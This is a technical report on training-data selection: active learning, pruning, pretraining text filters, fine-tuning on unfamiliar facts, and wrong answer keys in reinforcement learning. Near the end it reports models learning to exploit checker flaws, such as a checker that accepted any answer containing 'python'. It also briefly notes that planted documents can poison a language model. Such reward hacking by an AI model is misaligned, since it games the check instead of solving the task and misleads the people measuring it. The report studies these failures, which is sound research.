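Active learning chooses which unlabelled examples people should label next. A wrong label can't directly cause it to pick an example, because the example has no label yet. But it often picks inputs the model is uncertain about, and more labels don't always resolve that uncertainty. A good model will stay uncertain about digits like the blurred one however many of them people label. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) calls the tendency to keep requesting such labels "noise-seeking", and proves that an algorithm allowed to abstain from predicting can avoid it.

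Some methods instead look for inputs on which several versions of a model disagree, which helps to avoid ambiguous cases but not irrelevant ones. In an earlier workshop paper, *Prioritized training on points that are learnable, worth learning*, Mindermann, Razzak and colleagues (2021) added images of pure white noise to a set of digit images. BALD, a disagreement-based method, was no better than random selection at avoiding the noise, which made up about 20% of the images selected by each.

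Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021), in *Mind Your Outliers!*, found that active learning fails more broadly in visual question answering, where a model answers questions about pictures. They compared eight ways of choosing examples, including random choice, using five models and four datasets of 4,000 to 900,000 questions. No method reliably beat random choice, and some did worse.

To find out why, Karamcheti and colleagues trained a model on all the data and calculated each example's confidence and variability, as in Data Maps. Both were low for 25% to 30% of the examples. They call these examples "collective outliers" because they form groups that share a particular difficulty. Some questions required the model to read text in the picture or know what a symbol means. Others had several correct answers, such as a question about what is on a shelf that holds many objects. In random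 samples of 100 collective outliers from two of the datasets, every example belonged to such a group.

Active learning methods select outliers for different reasons. Uncertainty-based methods select them because models have low confidence in their answers, and methods like BALD do so because different versions of a model disagree. Diversity-based methods select outliers because they differ from the examples already labelled, then select more because the models fail to learn useful representations from the first ones. Random selection picks outliers only in proportion to their share of the data.

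Karamcheti and colleagues then removed the examples with the lowest product of confidence and variability and ran the methods again. With half the pool removed, active learning needed two to three times fewer labels than random selection to reach the same accuracy. The advantage was smaller with 25% removed and smaller still with 10%.

This is good evidence that the hard groups were a large part of the problem, but it isn't a practical remedy because the researchers needed every label to decide what to remove. Removing half of the pool must also have removed many examples that weren't outliers, since outliers made up at most 30% of it.

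The questions that require reading text also aren't OOD, since people wrote them and a user might well want the system to read a sign. In this report's terms, they are complex examples, which a model that could read text might learn easily. Removing them makes active learning more efficient on the remaining questions, but a model trained without them won't learn to answer them.

### Pruning: keep the hard or the easy examples?

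Pruning deletes examples before training, so the model has no later chance to learn from them. Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, found that it is better to keep the hard examples when the starting dataset is large and the easy ones when it is small.

They derived this for a linear classifier that learns from the labels of another linear classifier, the teacher. An example's margin is its distance from the teacher's boundary between the two classes, and hard examples have small margins. Examples far from the boundary show roughly where it lies, while those near it fix its exact position. A model with little data must learn the rough position first, and may overfit if trained only on hard examples. With plenty of data, the model can readily learn the rough position, and most further easy examples are redundant.

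With randomly chosen data, the error in this model is inversely proportional to the number of examples, so halving the error takes twice as many examples. Keeping only the hardest examples, and pruning a larger share as the original dataset grows, can make the error fall at least exponentially with the number kept. Each halving then takes at most a roughly constant number of extra examples. Sorscher and colleagues also found the switch from easy to hard examples when they trained ResNet-18 on pruned versions of CIFAR-10.

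The exponential gain requires an almost perfect hardness score. In practice, another model has to estimate the margins. If its boundary is at an angle of 10° to the teacher's, an error rate of about 5.6%, keeping less than 24% of the data eventually has no benefit. At 20°, the limit is 46%.

Results on ImageNet were more modest. With the best scores, including the memorisation score, training on the hardest 80% of images roughly matched training on all of them. Most of the other scores did worse. Selecting images by any of the scores made class imbalance worse, so Sorscher and colleagues had to limit how unequal the classes could become. They describe the hardest images as looking like "idiosyncratic outliers".

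The theory doesn't cover those outliers, because it assumes that the teacher labels every example correctly and that all inputs come from the target distribution. In a real dataset, keeping the hardest examples also keeps the strays. If the post office kept the hardest 20% of its 50,250 images, and these included all 618 lone images, the strays' share of the data would rise from 0.5% to 2.5%.

Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025), in *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, extend the theory to imperfect labels. Their linear model has a true labelling rule, a possibly worse rule that labels the training data, and a third used to judge which examples are hard. When data are plentiful and difficulty is judged almost perfectly, keeping the hard examples works best if the labels are also nearly perfect, but keeping the easy ones works best if the labels are poor. Poor labels are most often wrong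 near the decision boundary, where the hard examples are.

They also compared keeping hard examples with not pruning at all. In their simulations, pruning lowered the error only when data were plentiful and the labels were good. Otherwise, it was better to keep everything. This supports Sorscher and colleagues' rule but narrows the conditions under which keeping hard examples helps.

In an experiment on ImageNet, Dohmatob and colleagues trained a model on part of the data, then used it to label images and judge their difficulty. Keeping easy images worked better when that model had trained on 160,000 images, but keeping hard ones worked better when it had trained on 1.2 million. The larger training set also made the model's labels more accurate, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of more data from that of better labels.

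### Dropping what the model already knows

Some recent methods remove easy examples temporarily, so that the model can return to them later. Choi (2026), in *LACS*, skips the examples on which the model is most confident in any class, whether or not that class is the recorded label. If c is the model's highest class probability for an example, the method skips the example when c is at least

τ log(average of e^(c/τ) over the batch) + τ log(1/ρ)

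where τ and ρ are settings. The threshold depends on the whole batch. With τ = 0.2 and ρ = 0.7, suppose the model has a confidence of 0.7 on 40% of a batch and 0.5 on the rest. The threshold is then 0.68, and the method skips the 40%. If the more confident group made up 60% of the batch, the threshold would be 0.71 and nothing would be skipped. When ρ is below 1, the skipped share can never exceed it.

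On CIFAR-10, LACS skipped the backward pass, the compute-heavy step that calculates the gradients, for 29% of examples. Its accuracy was 89.8%, almost the same as for ordinary training and about one percentage point higher than when the same number of examples were skipped at random. But training took 397 seconds instead of 313, because the implementation first had to run the model on every example to measure its confidence. Reusing older confidence values could avoid this, but Choi didn't test that on neural networks. In a language model, LACS skipped 11.5% of the backward passes and raised the validation loss from 1.520 to 1.569.

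LACS ignores labels, so it treats the post office's unusual images differently than high-loss selection does. The half-trained network's highest probability was 0.8 for both the curled 7 and the mislabelled 7, so LACS would skip both if it skipped ordinary 7s whose highest probability was also 0.8. It would keep the cat, whose highest probability was only 0.1, and probably the blurred digit.

In one CIFAR-10 experiment, confident mistakes made up only about 1.8% of the examples LACS skipped, so skipping them had little effect on overall accuracy. But they may include rare examples that the network hasn't yet learned. Choi also tried a version that reads the labels and skips only examples the network classifies both confidently and correctly. Its accuracy was 90.2%, compared with 89.7% for LACS in the same experiment, though with three runs each the difference could be chance. This version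 would keep training on the curled 7, but it would also keep training on the mislabelled one.

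## How does the distinction apply to language models?

A photograph of a cat is OOD for the post office's machine, which only has to read digits. It is much harder to say what is OOD for a general language model, because people may ask it about nearly anything. Most of its training text comes from collections like Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages that includes recipes, court rulings, song lyrics and spam. No single task defines the target distribution, so the people who build the training set have to choose that distribution themselves, usually by picking some text they consider good. Their choice can determine whether a forum post counts as a rare, valid example or as noise.

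### How text filters choose a target

During pretraining, the first and longest stage, a language model trains on up to trillions of tokens of text from documents selected with filters. A perplexity filter scores each document with a small language model trained on trusted text, such as Wikipedia. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so an average loss of 3 gives a perplexity of about 20, as if the model were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens at every step. The filter removes documents with high perplexity. A post in dialect, a page of chemical formulas and a string of random characters may all have high perplexity, while a page that repeats the same advertising slogan may have low perplexity. Perplexity therefore measures how much a document differs from the trusted text, but not where the document came from or whether it is useful.

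Many developers now use quality classifiers, which Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, examine in detail. The builder collects a small reference set of good documents, trains a classifier to tell them from ordinary web pages, and keeps the web pages with the highest scores. An ideal classifier, trained on equal numbers of each, gives document x the score

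p_ref(x) / [p_ref(x) + p_web(x)]

where p_ref and p_web are the densities of the reference set and the web. Suppose one kind of page makes up 2% of the reference set and 4% of the web, and another makes up 1% and 0.1%. The first kind scores 0.33 and the second 0.91. The filter prefers the second kind, even though it is less typical of the reference set, because it is so much rarer on the web.

Nait Saada and colleagues trained models with 350 million parameters on text filtered using five reference sets. With four of the sets, stricter filtering generally raised accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. But with every reference set except ARC-Easy, the model's loss on the reference set first fell and then rose as the filter became stricter. With two of the sets, models trained with the strictest filters predicted the reference set worse than models trained on unfiltered text.

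To find out why, they divided one reference set into tenths by classifier score. As the filter became stricter, the loss kept falling on the top tenth but rose sharply on the bottom tenth, which most resembled ordinary web pages. So a strict filter can discard text that belongs to the target its builder chose. Accuracy improved because the top tenth happened to be closest to the science questions.

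The choice of reference set also affects whether filtering helps. *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models* (2025) compared two filters for German web text. Filtering with a classifier trained on one reference set improved the model, while filtering with one trained to recognise textbook-like writing gave no improvement over unfiltered text.

### What the filters remove

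Dialects are a clear case of valid text that filters tend to remove. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) studied African American Language, a variety of English with its own consistent grammar. Of 16 automated filters run on web documents, 13 were more likely to remove texts in this variety than texts in mainstream English. African American Language made up 0.18% of documents in RedPajama-v2, which has little filtering, and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only highly educational text.

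C4, another collection, leaves out every document that contains a word from a block list. Deas and colleagues measured the effect of this filter alone and found that it removed about 8% of all documents but 37% of those in African American Language. These counts are rough, because a classifier identified the dialect, and human annotators found features of the dialect in fewer than half of the texts they checked. Many of the other texts were lists of search terms or musicians' names, so some of what the block list removed was probably junk. A filter that doesn't distinguish junk from genuine dialect has the same weakness as trimming by loss.

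Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, measured how much of Common Crawl five filters keep.

| Filter | What it removes | Text kept |
|---|---|---|
| Stop words | Documents with fewer than two common English words, such as "the" | 50.4% |
| Repetition | Documents with many duplicated lines or phrases | 45.3% |
| English | Documents that a classifier doesn't recognise as English | 28.2% |
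| RefinedWeb | All of the above, with similar rules | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline | Duplicates and low-scoring documents among those RefinedWeb keeps | 2.1% |

Much of the text the English filter removes must be ordinary writing in other languages, which is out of distribution only if the builder wants a model for English.

They then trained models on a sample of 670 million tokens and on its five filtered versions, and measured the loss on three collections of fairly clean English text. A model with 15 million parameters had a higher loss when trained on the unfiltered sample than on any of the first four filtered versions. For models with at least 330 million parameters, the unfiltered sample gave the lowest loss after enough training, so text from outside the apparent target had improved predictions on the target.

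This result depends on text being scarce. The DCLM-Baseline version contained about 14 million tokens, so a run of 5 billion tokens would repeat it some 350 times. Filtering usually helped in experiments by Nait Saada and colleagues, who always had enough filtered text to avoid repetition. Mohri and colleagues extrapolate that training on all of Common Crawl would beat training on its RefinedWeb version at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, some 2,000 times the figure they cite for the largest training runs. They expect filtering to remain important when computing power is the limit.

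### Junk and falsehood

Mohri and colleagues also added junk to the sample, either random strings of letters or real web documents with their words shuffled. Both raised the smallest model's loss. For a model with 330 million parameters, adding shuffled documents eventually lowered the loss, except when they outnumbered the original text eight to one, and that run was still improving when it ended. A shuffled sentence that mentions France and Paris still has those words close together, so a model can learn something from it. With random strings, the gap in loss compared with training on the original sample alone mostly narrowed as the models grew.

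Their explanation is that a large model can handle junk separately from useful text. They prove a version of this for a linear model that has room for only r patterns. If the data contain more than r, the model loses the weakest, and rarer patterns tend to be weaker. Common junk could therefore keep a small model from learning rare, valid text, while a larger model would have room for both.

The separation works only if the model can distinguish the junk from normal text. The shuffled documents gave no advantage at the first token of a document, where nothing yet shows whether the words are in order. Mohri and colleagues similarly expect harm from text that looks normal but contradicts the target, such as many statements that the capital of France is Copenhagen. In the terms used for classifiers, they expect wrong labels to harm large models but covariate shift not to.

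They argue that Common Crawl contains few such falsehoods. They searched for documents related to questions in four academic subjects, including astronomy and genetics, and had a language model judge whether each document supported or contradicted the correct answer. Supporting documents outnumbered contradicting ones by at least twelve to one, though the ratio could be much worse for more contested subjects. Even a low share of bad text can be harmful. Souly and colleagues reported in October 2025 that a small, fixed number of planted documents can change a language model's behaviour.

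### Selecting single tokens

A useful document can contain useless passages, such as a cookie notice above a news article. Rho-1, a method from 2024, therefore scores individual tokens. Like RHO-LOSS, it subtracts a reference loss from the main model's loss, but its reference loss comes from a model trained on carefully chosen text. The main model still receives the whole document as input but trains only on the highest-scoring tokens.

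Suppose the current loss is 4 on both a random tracking code and the last word of a theorem, and the reference losses are 3.9 and 1. Subtracting the reference loss from the current loss gives scores of 0.1 and 3, so the model trains on the theorem's last word and skips the code. A dialect word that is rare in the reference text could have the same losses as the tracking code, and the method would then skip it too. Scoring individual tokens makes the selection finer, but what counts as learnable still depends on the reference text the builder chooses.

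### Unfamiliar facts in fine-tuning

After pretraining, developers fine-tune the model on a much smaller set of instructions and good answers. Some of these answers contain facts that the model didn't learn in pretraining. If the facts are true and users might ask about them, these are hard but valid in-distribution examples, yet training on them can make the model less accurate about other things.

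In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues reproduced this effect, which Gekhman and colleagues had reported in 2024. They asked a language model each question 20 times, varying the examples in the prompt. They counted a fact as known if the model always answered correctly and as unknown if it never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts and tested it on other known facts.

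Accuracy on the test facts reached 93% in the first two epochs, as the model learned the question-and-answer format. It then fell by about 15 points while the model learned the unknown facts. When the training set contained only known facts, accuracy ended at 96%, so fine-tuning alone didn't cause the fall. Kaplan and colleagues call the resulting errors hallucinations, but they count only questions that the model could answer before fine-tuning. This means the experiment measures forgetting, which is narrower than a general tendency to make things up.

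Other studies also found that training on unfamiliar facts harms models. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) cites controlled experiments that found more false statements in short answers, in long texts and after instruction tuning. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) found that the errors spread to other tasks. The errors increased most when every example of one type of knowledge was new, even if there were few such examples.

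Kaplan and colleagues also tested what makes a new fact harmful. They invented 10,000 places, assigned each to a real country, and varied how much the names resembled those of real cities. They measured resemblance by the cosine similarity between the model's internal representations of the names. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way.

| Invented names | Similarity to real cities | Fall in accuracy on known facts |
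|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee" | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Name-like, with two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Name-like, with one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like, such as "Bergadena" | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

All of these facts are OOD by origin, because a program made them up, and the most ordinary-looking ones lowered accuracy the most. With a million invented places, those with name-like names lowered it by 39 points, and those with random identifiers by at most 4. Image classifiers show a similar pattern, since an ordinary 7 labelled 1 interferes more with a network's ability to recognize 7s than a cat labelled 7 does.

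Kaplan and colleagues explain this by treating the model as a memory that links a vector for each subject to an answer. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also raises the score of "Greece" for Milan, in proportion to

learning rate × (vector for Bergadena · vector for Milan)

The interference from many new facts then grows with their number times their average squared similarity to the old subject. This correctly predicts the order of the four rows in the table. However, a million random identifiers interfered less than 10,000 name-like places, while the cosines in the table, taken at face value, imply that they should interfere more. There are a hundred times as many identifiers, and their squared similarity isn't nearly a hundred times smaller. Kaplan and colleagues present the account as qualitative, and it explains the effect of similarity better than the effect of scale.

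A developer who doesn't need the new facts can leave them out, or update only the model's attention layers, which pass information between tokens. With attention-only training, the model learned the format but only 1% of the unknown facts, and its accuracy on the test facts stayed at 93%. A developer who does need the new facts can use self-distillation, which penalizes the model for moving its output probabilities away from those of a copy saved after the first epoch. The model then learned almost as many new facts as it did without the penalty, and its accuracy on old ones fell by only 2 points. On 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, ordinary fine-tuning lowered factual accuracy by 7.4 points from its peak, self-distillation by 1.7 and attention-only training by 0.9.

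### Hard problems in reinforcement learning

Developers also train language models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model writes several attempts at a problem, and a program gives each one a reward of 1 if its final answer matches an answer key and 0 if it doesn't. The widely used algorithm GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) then compares each attempt with the others. As Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, set out, the advantage of attempt i is

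Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training weights each attempt by its advantage, making attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The weights for 16 attempts are as follows.

| Attempts that match the key | Weight of each match | Weight of each miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
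| 8 | 1 | −1 |
| 15 | 0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

If every attempt at a problem fails, the rewards are all equal and the problem gives no training signal. The failures don't show whether the problem is hard but valid, has no solution or has a wrong answer key, or whether the checker rejected correct answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, cites an audit of 226,000 rejected answers in which 38.5% were correct, mostly written in a form that the checker didn't recognise. More attempts help only gradually. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will fail all 16 attempts in 85% of groups.

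A problem the model always fails wastes computation but doesn't push the model in a wrong direction. An attempt that matches a wrong answer key can. Suppose 15 attempts reach the true answer and one makes a mistake that happens to match the key. The mistaken attempt gets a weight of about 3.9, and each correct attempt gets −0.26. A single success in 16 attempts at a hard, correctly keyed problem also gets 3.9, so the advantage can't distinguish a rare correct solution from a rewarded error, much as EL2N couldn't distinguish the curled 7 from the mislabelled one.

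### What wrong keys cost

Several studies had found that this kind of training works surprisingly well even with wrong answer keys. Shao and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model trained entirely on wrong answers came within 5% of one trained on correct answers on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Zhu and Kang inspected 20 of those supposedly wrong answers and found that 8 were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checker failed to recognise an equivalent form of the correct answer.

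They then searched the whole set for correct answers using language models, a symbolic checker and manual inspection, and removed 16.4% of it. They may have missed some, because if only 16.4% of the answers were correct, a random sample of 20 would contain 8 or more correct answers only about 1% of the time. If so, the experiments understate the harm.

When Zhu and Kang trained the same model on the remaining 12,769 problems, its accuracy was 8% to 10% lower than with correct keys. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format. The loss in accuracy grew with the share of wrong keys, from 1.5 points when 10% were wrong to 9.8 points when all were. When half the keys were wrong, five algorithms meant to make training more stable or robust did not consistently improve on GRPO.

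The wrong keys in this experiment were the model's own earlier mistakes, so its new attempts often matched them, and its average reward was about two and a half times as high as with correct keys. Zhu and Kang describe a loop in which training entrenches errors the model already tends to make. Using random whole numbers as keys did even more harm and left the model worse than before training. Part of the reason may be that, although attempts would seldom match such a key, each match could get a weight of up to 3.9.

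Zhu and Kang's evidence from human errors is closer to practice. They checked 600 training examples by hand from BIRD, a dataset of questions with matching database queries, and corrected 372 of them (62%). They then trained five models on the original and the corrected versions. Accuracy was 5.7% to 12.1% lower with the original version. Both versions contained the same 600 examples, so the difference comes from the corrections and not from the choice of problems.

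### Random errors and repeated errors

Gupta and Joshi argue that the conflict between these findings and the claims of robustness mostly disappears once the type of error is clear. Suppose a checker accepts a share ρ₊ of wrong answers and rejects a share ρ₋ of right ones, regardless of what the answers contain. On average, a right answer then earns more reward than a wrong one by

J = 1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋

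If 40% of rewards are flipped, J is 0.2, and learning should be slower but still go in the right direction. At 50%, J is 0 and the model should learn nothing. These predictions broadly match Lv and colleagues' experiments, which Gupta and Joshi cite. One model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 4.8% to 72.0% with rewards flipped on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. At 50%, it didn't learn. But another model collapsed at 30%, where the formula predicts only slower learning.

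Wrong keys that match a model's habitual mistakes don't average out in this way, because they reward the same error each time. Still, the measured losses are closer than the papers' conclusions suggest. Lv and colleagues' model lost 3.8 points on MATH-500 with 40% of questions affected. Zhu and Kang's best result on the same benchmark with half of the keys wrong was about 3 points below the result with clean data. The models and algorithms differed, so the comparison is loose, but part of the disagreement seems to be about whether a loss of three or four points is small.

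Some of the apparent robustness also comes from the models tested. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards raised the MATH-500 accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. The gains from random rewards largely vanished on newer problems, and two other families of models improved little or got worse. In another study, the same Qwen model could complete 55% of the MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each problem's text, compared with 4% for a Llama model. The Qwen model had therefore probably seen many of the problems in pretraining. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model.

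The worst errors described in the review are those that a model can learn to trigger, because it can exploit them on every problem, while a wrong answer in the key affects only one. In one artificial test, the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", and the model's true accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker.

### Filtering problems by pass rate

Since problems that a model always solves or always fails give no training signal, developers often select problems by pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Zyphra did this for a reasoning model with 8 billion parameters. The first stage of reinforcement learning used 84,604 problems with an earlier pass rate of at most 75%, most of them far below that. Between major stages, Zyphra retested the problems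 on the current model and removed those that had become too easy.

In another stage, 400 programs generated puzzles of adjustable difficulty. The developers initially set each program to a level at which the model solved about half of the puzzles. During training, the difficulty rose when more than 70% of the attempts in a group succeeded and fell when none did. This works well for generated puzzles because the program that makes a puzzle can also check its solution. Ordinary problems have a fixed difficulty, and somebody has to write their answer keys.

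An upper limit on the pass rate removes easy problems but keeps those with wrong answer keys, because a model's attempts seldom match a wrong key. Suppose 5% of 10,000 problems have wrong keys and low pass rates, and 60% of the correctly keyed problems are too easy. The filter leaves 3,800 problems with correct keys and 500 with wrong ones, so the share with wrong keys rises from 5% to nearly 12%. Pruning an image dataset to keep only the hardest images raises the share of outliers in the same way.

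ZAYA1-8B's version of the advantage adds to this risk. It divides by the group's mean reward instead of the standard deviation, to give harder problems more influence. If only one of 16 attempts matches the answer key, that attempt gets a weight of 15 instead of 3.9, even if the key is wrong. Washbourne and colleagues could usually trace a stall in training to problems that were too easy, problems that were practically impossible within the allowed length, or faults in the data or checker that made a shortcut easier than real reasoning. They also report that small errors in the checker matter more as the model approaches the limit of what it can learn from a set of problems.

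Reinforcement learning as a whole raised the model's score on the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 68.3% to 89.1%. The developers didn't test the stages separately, so the contribution of pass-rate filtering is unknown.

If 14 of 16 failed attempts agree on an answer that differs from the key, the key is worth checking, just as a label other than 7 is worth checking on an image that resembles thousands of 7s. But a model can make the same mistake repeatedly. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, the most common answer was wrong on 26% of MATH-500 problems and on 73% of the harder 2024 AIME problems. Agreement among attempts is therefore the weakest evidence of a wrong key on the hardest problems, where a low pass rate is also most likely to reflect real difficulty, so somebody has to check the key itself.
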